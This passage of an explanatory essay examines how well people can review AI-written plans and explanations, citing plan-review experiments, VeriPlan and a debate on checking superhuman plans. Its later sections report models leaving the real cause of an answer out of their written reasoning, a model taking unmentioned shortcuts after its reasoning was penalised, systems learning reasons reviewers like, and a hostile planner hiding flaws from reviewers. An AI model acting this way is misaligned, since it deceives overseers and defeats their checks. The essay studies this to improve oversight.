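The averages are a poor guide to any particular case, because the results vary enormously and cover measures from speed to creative quality. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be compared with AI working alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage. More encouragingly for people who review plans, results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, as they would in a hospital that leaves rest hours to a checker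 and fairness to a manager. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison can't show what caused the difference.

### People reviewing an agent's plan

Most of these experiments concern single answers. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people review complete plans written by an AI agent for six everyday tasks. Three of the plans were good, and three had flaws that experts had identified. The reviewers said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result before the agent carried it out. About half of the reviewers, in two groups, could not edit the plans.

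| Task | Plan | Reviewers who distrusted it (two groups) | Correct results when the agent worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11% and 20% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 21% and 11% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 10% and 3% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 6% and 3% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 13% and 16% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 19% and 19% | 6% |

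On average, reviewers distrusted about 13 percent of the flawed plans and about 13 percent of the good ones, so their distrust did not separate the two. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, since some flawed plans worked anyway, and the good plan for the trip usually failed because the agent chose the wrong itinerary while carrying it out.

It is fairer to judge them by results. The currency and travel plans nearly always failed, and reviewers approved them 83 percent of the time. The alarm and flight plans nearly always worked, and reviewers approved them 90 percent of the time. How much an approval should change anyone's mind depends on the ratio of these figures:

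odds after approval = odds before × (share of working plans approved ÷ share of failing plans approved).

The ratio is about 1.09, so if a plan had a 50 percent chance of working before the review, a reviewer's approval would raise that to only about 52 percent.

The currency plan shows how easily people miss a flaw. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. The reviewers had learned about the one-action limit in a tutorial. They could read the plan and knew its purpose, but most didn't connect the limit with that step.

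Reviewers who could edit the plans improved this one slightly, from an average of 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale. But their edits also lowered the scores of perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Watching the agent work helped more with the trip to Japan, where people could reject the wrong itinerary when it appeared, but only about 23 percent of those trips ended correctly, compared with 6 percent when nobody intervened.

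The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its mistakes may not be typical of theirs. A better agent would make fewer mistakes, but those could be harder to see. The reviewers were also online workers with little at stake, who earned a 5 pence bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result. A hospital manager who must answer for a schedule has much more reason to look closely, and the maze experiments suggest that this would help.

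### Rules that people can inspect

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) combines a person's judgement with an automatic check. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and GPT-4 writes a plan. GPT-4 also extracts the user's rules and translates them into formal logic, then back into English so that the user can confirm or correct them. The user sets each rule's strictness with a slider. A model checker then searches every state the plan can reach for broken rules. If it finds any, GPT-4 tries again, up to three times in all.

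In one test task, a counsellor has to take three relatives to another room, one at a time. The second relative must never be alone with the first or the third. The counsellor can take the second relative across, return for the first, bring the second back, take the third across, and return for the second. One participant had not thought of bringing anyone back until the system suggested it.

Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions, each on two of three tasks, and rated them on seven-point scales. One version had no sliders, one did not let users correct the rules, and one was GPT-4 alone. People rated the full system significantly more useful than all three. They also rated its plans better than those from GPT-4 alone or the version whose rules they could not correct, and they were more satisfied with it than with either. They did not find it significantly easier to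 use.

These are all opinions, and Lee and colleagues did not report how many bad plans people accepted under each condition, so the study can't show that the system helped anyone catch one. According to the interviews, when people could not correct the rules, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts because they saw that the system had misunderstood what they wanted. People can therefore notice at least some errors in a specification when it is written in plain English. But nobody counted the errors they missed, and since GPT-4 also wrote the English version, a mistake in the logic might not appear in the English.

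The sliders weaken the guarantee because the system can still call a plan valid, with a warning, when it breaks a rule that the user has made less than fully strict. The task described it as a safety requirement that nobody walk through the hospital without the counsellor, but one participant set this rule to 70 percent, hoping to negotiate.

None of these studies tested what the nurse did. Researchers could test it by giving hospital staff schedules that satisfy every written rule, with some containing a problem the rules don't cover. They would give only half the staff the reasons for each schedule. If that half found more of the problems without rejecting more good schedules, the case for understanding the plan would be much stronger.

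### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached its answer. An AI might guess the exit of a maze and then draw a path to it. If the path crosses no walls, the answer is right however the AI found it. Fok and Weld therefore argue that, for a single decision, whether people can check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful to the AI's reasoning.

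But a false rationale can do harm when people use it to decide what else to worry about. The reservoir's operators, for example, relaxed because they thought the planner was preparing for rain.

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what prompted the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer with no mention of the hint. Both models are now old, and newer ones may report their reasons more or less often.

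Training can make the problem worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google uses this example to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

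The same could happen to explanations of plans. If developers reward an AI system whenever reviewers approve its plans, the system may learn to give reasons that reviewers like, regardless of the plans' actual purpose. A similar pressure led to the summaries that hid an applicant's nationality in the loan experiment.

People can test a stated reason without trusting the system. If the stated reason for a large release is to make room for a storm, the operators can remove the storm from the forecast and request a new plan. If the release stays the same, the storm was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. But this tests only reasons in the system's explanation or ones the operators have thought of.

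### Plans beyond human ability

People could have done most of the tasks in these experiments themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to study the dangers of advanced AI, is concerned with plans that people could not have produced. He claims that people could not check the AI outputs that matter most, such as a plan to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. In his view, such a plan would work for reasons people don't know, so they could not tell a safe version from a disastrous one. A plan they could follow at every step would probably be too weak to do the job.

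Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the example of the diamond in the vault, thinks this is overconfident. He replies that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. AI systems could also contribute many separate pieces of safety research, which people could test one at a time, so safety need not depend on one large plan.

John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, objects that people can check work only as far as their own expertise allows. Someone who knows nothing about wiring can see that a new lamp lights up, but can't tell whether the cable behind the wall will overheat. Hiring an inspector doesn't solve this, because a person who can't recognise good wiring may not recognise a good inspector either. However, someone who studies wiring can safely delegate more of it.

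The evidence supports Christiano's view when an answer comes with something that is easy to check, such as a path through a maze. Mathematicians also confirmed the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but they had a one-line statement to check it against, and a plan that affects the whole world has none.

Wentworth's point fits the experiments on everyday plans, but knowing the relevant facts was not enough to catch every bad plan. The people who approved the currency plan had been told the rule it broke. They also needed to think of that rule while checking the plan, which becomes harder as a plan gets longer.

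No experiment described here tests Yudkowsky's claim directly, and failures on small tasks can't prove that people could never check a powerful plan. A team of specialists with months to work and help from other AI systems should do far better than an online worker reviewing a currency exchange. But their task might also be harder, because the mistakes in these experiments were accidental or introduced by the researchers, while a hostile system could search for the plan whose flaws its reviewers were least likely to notice.
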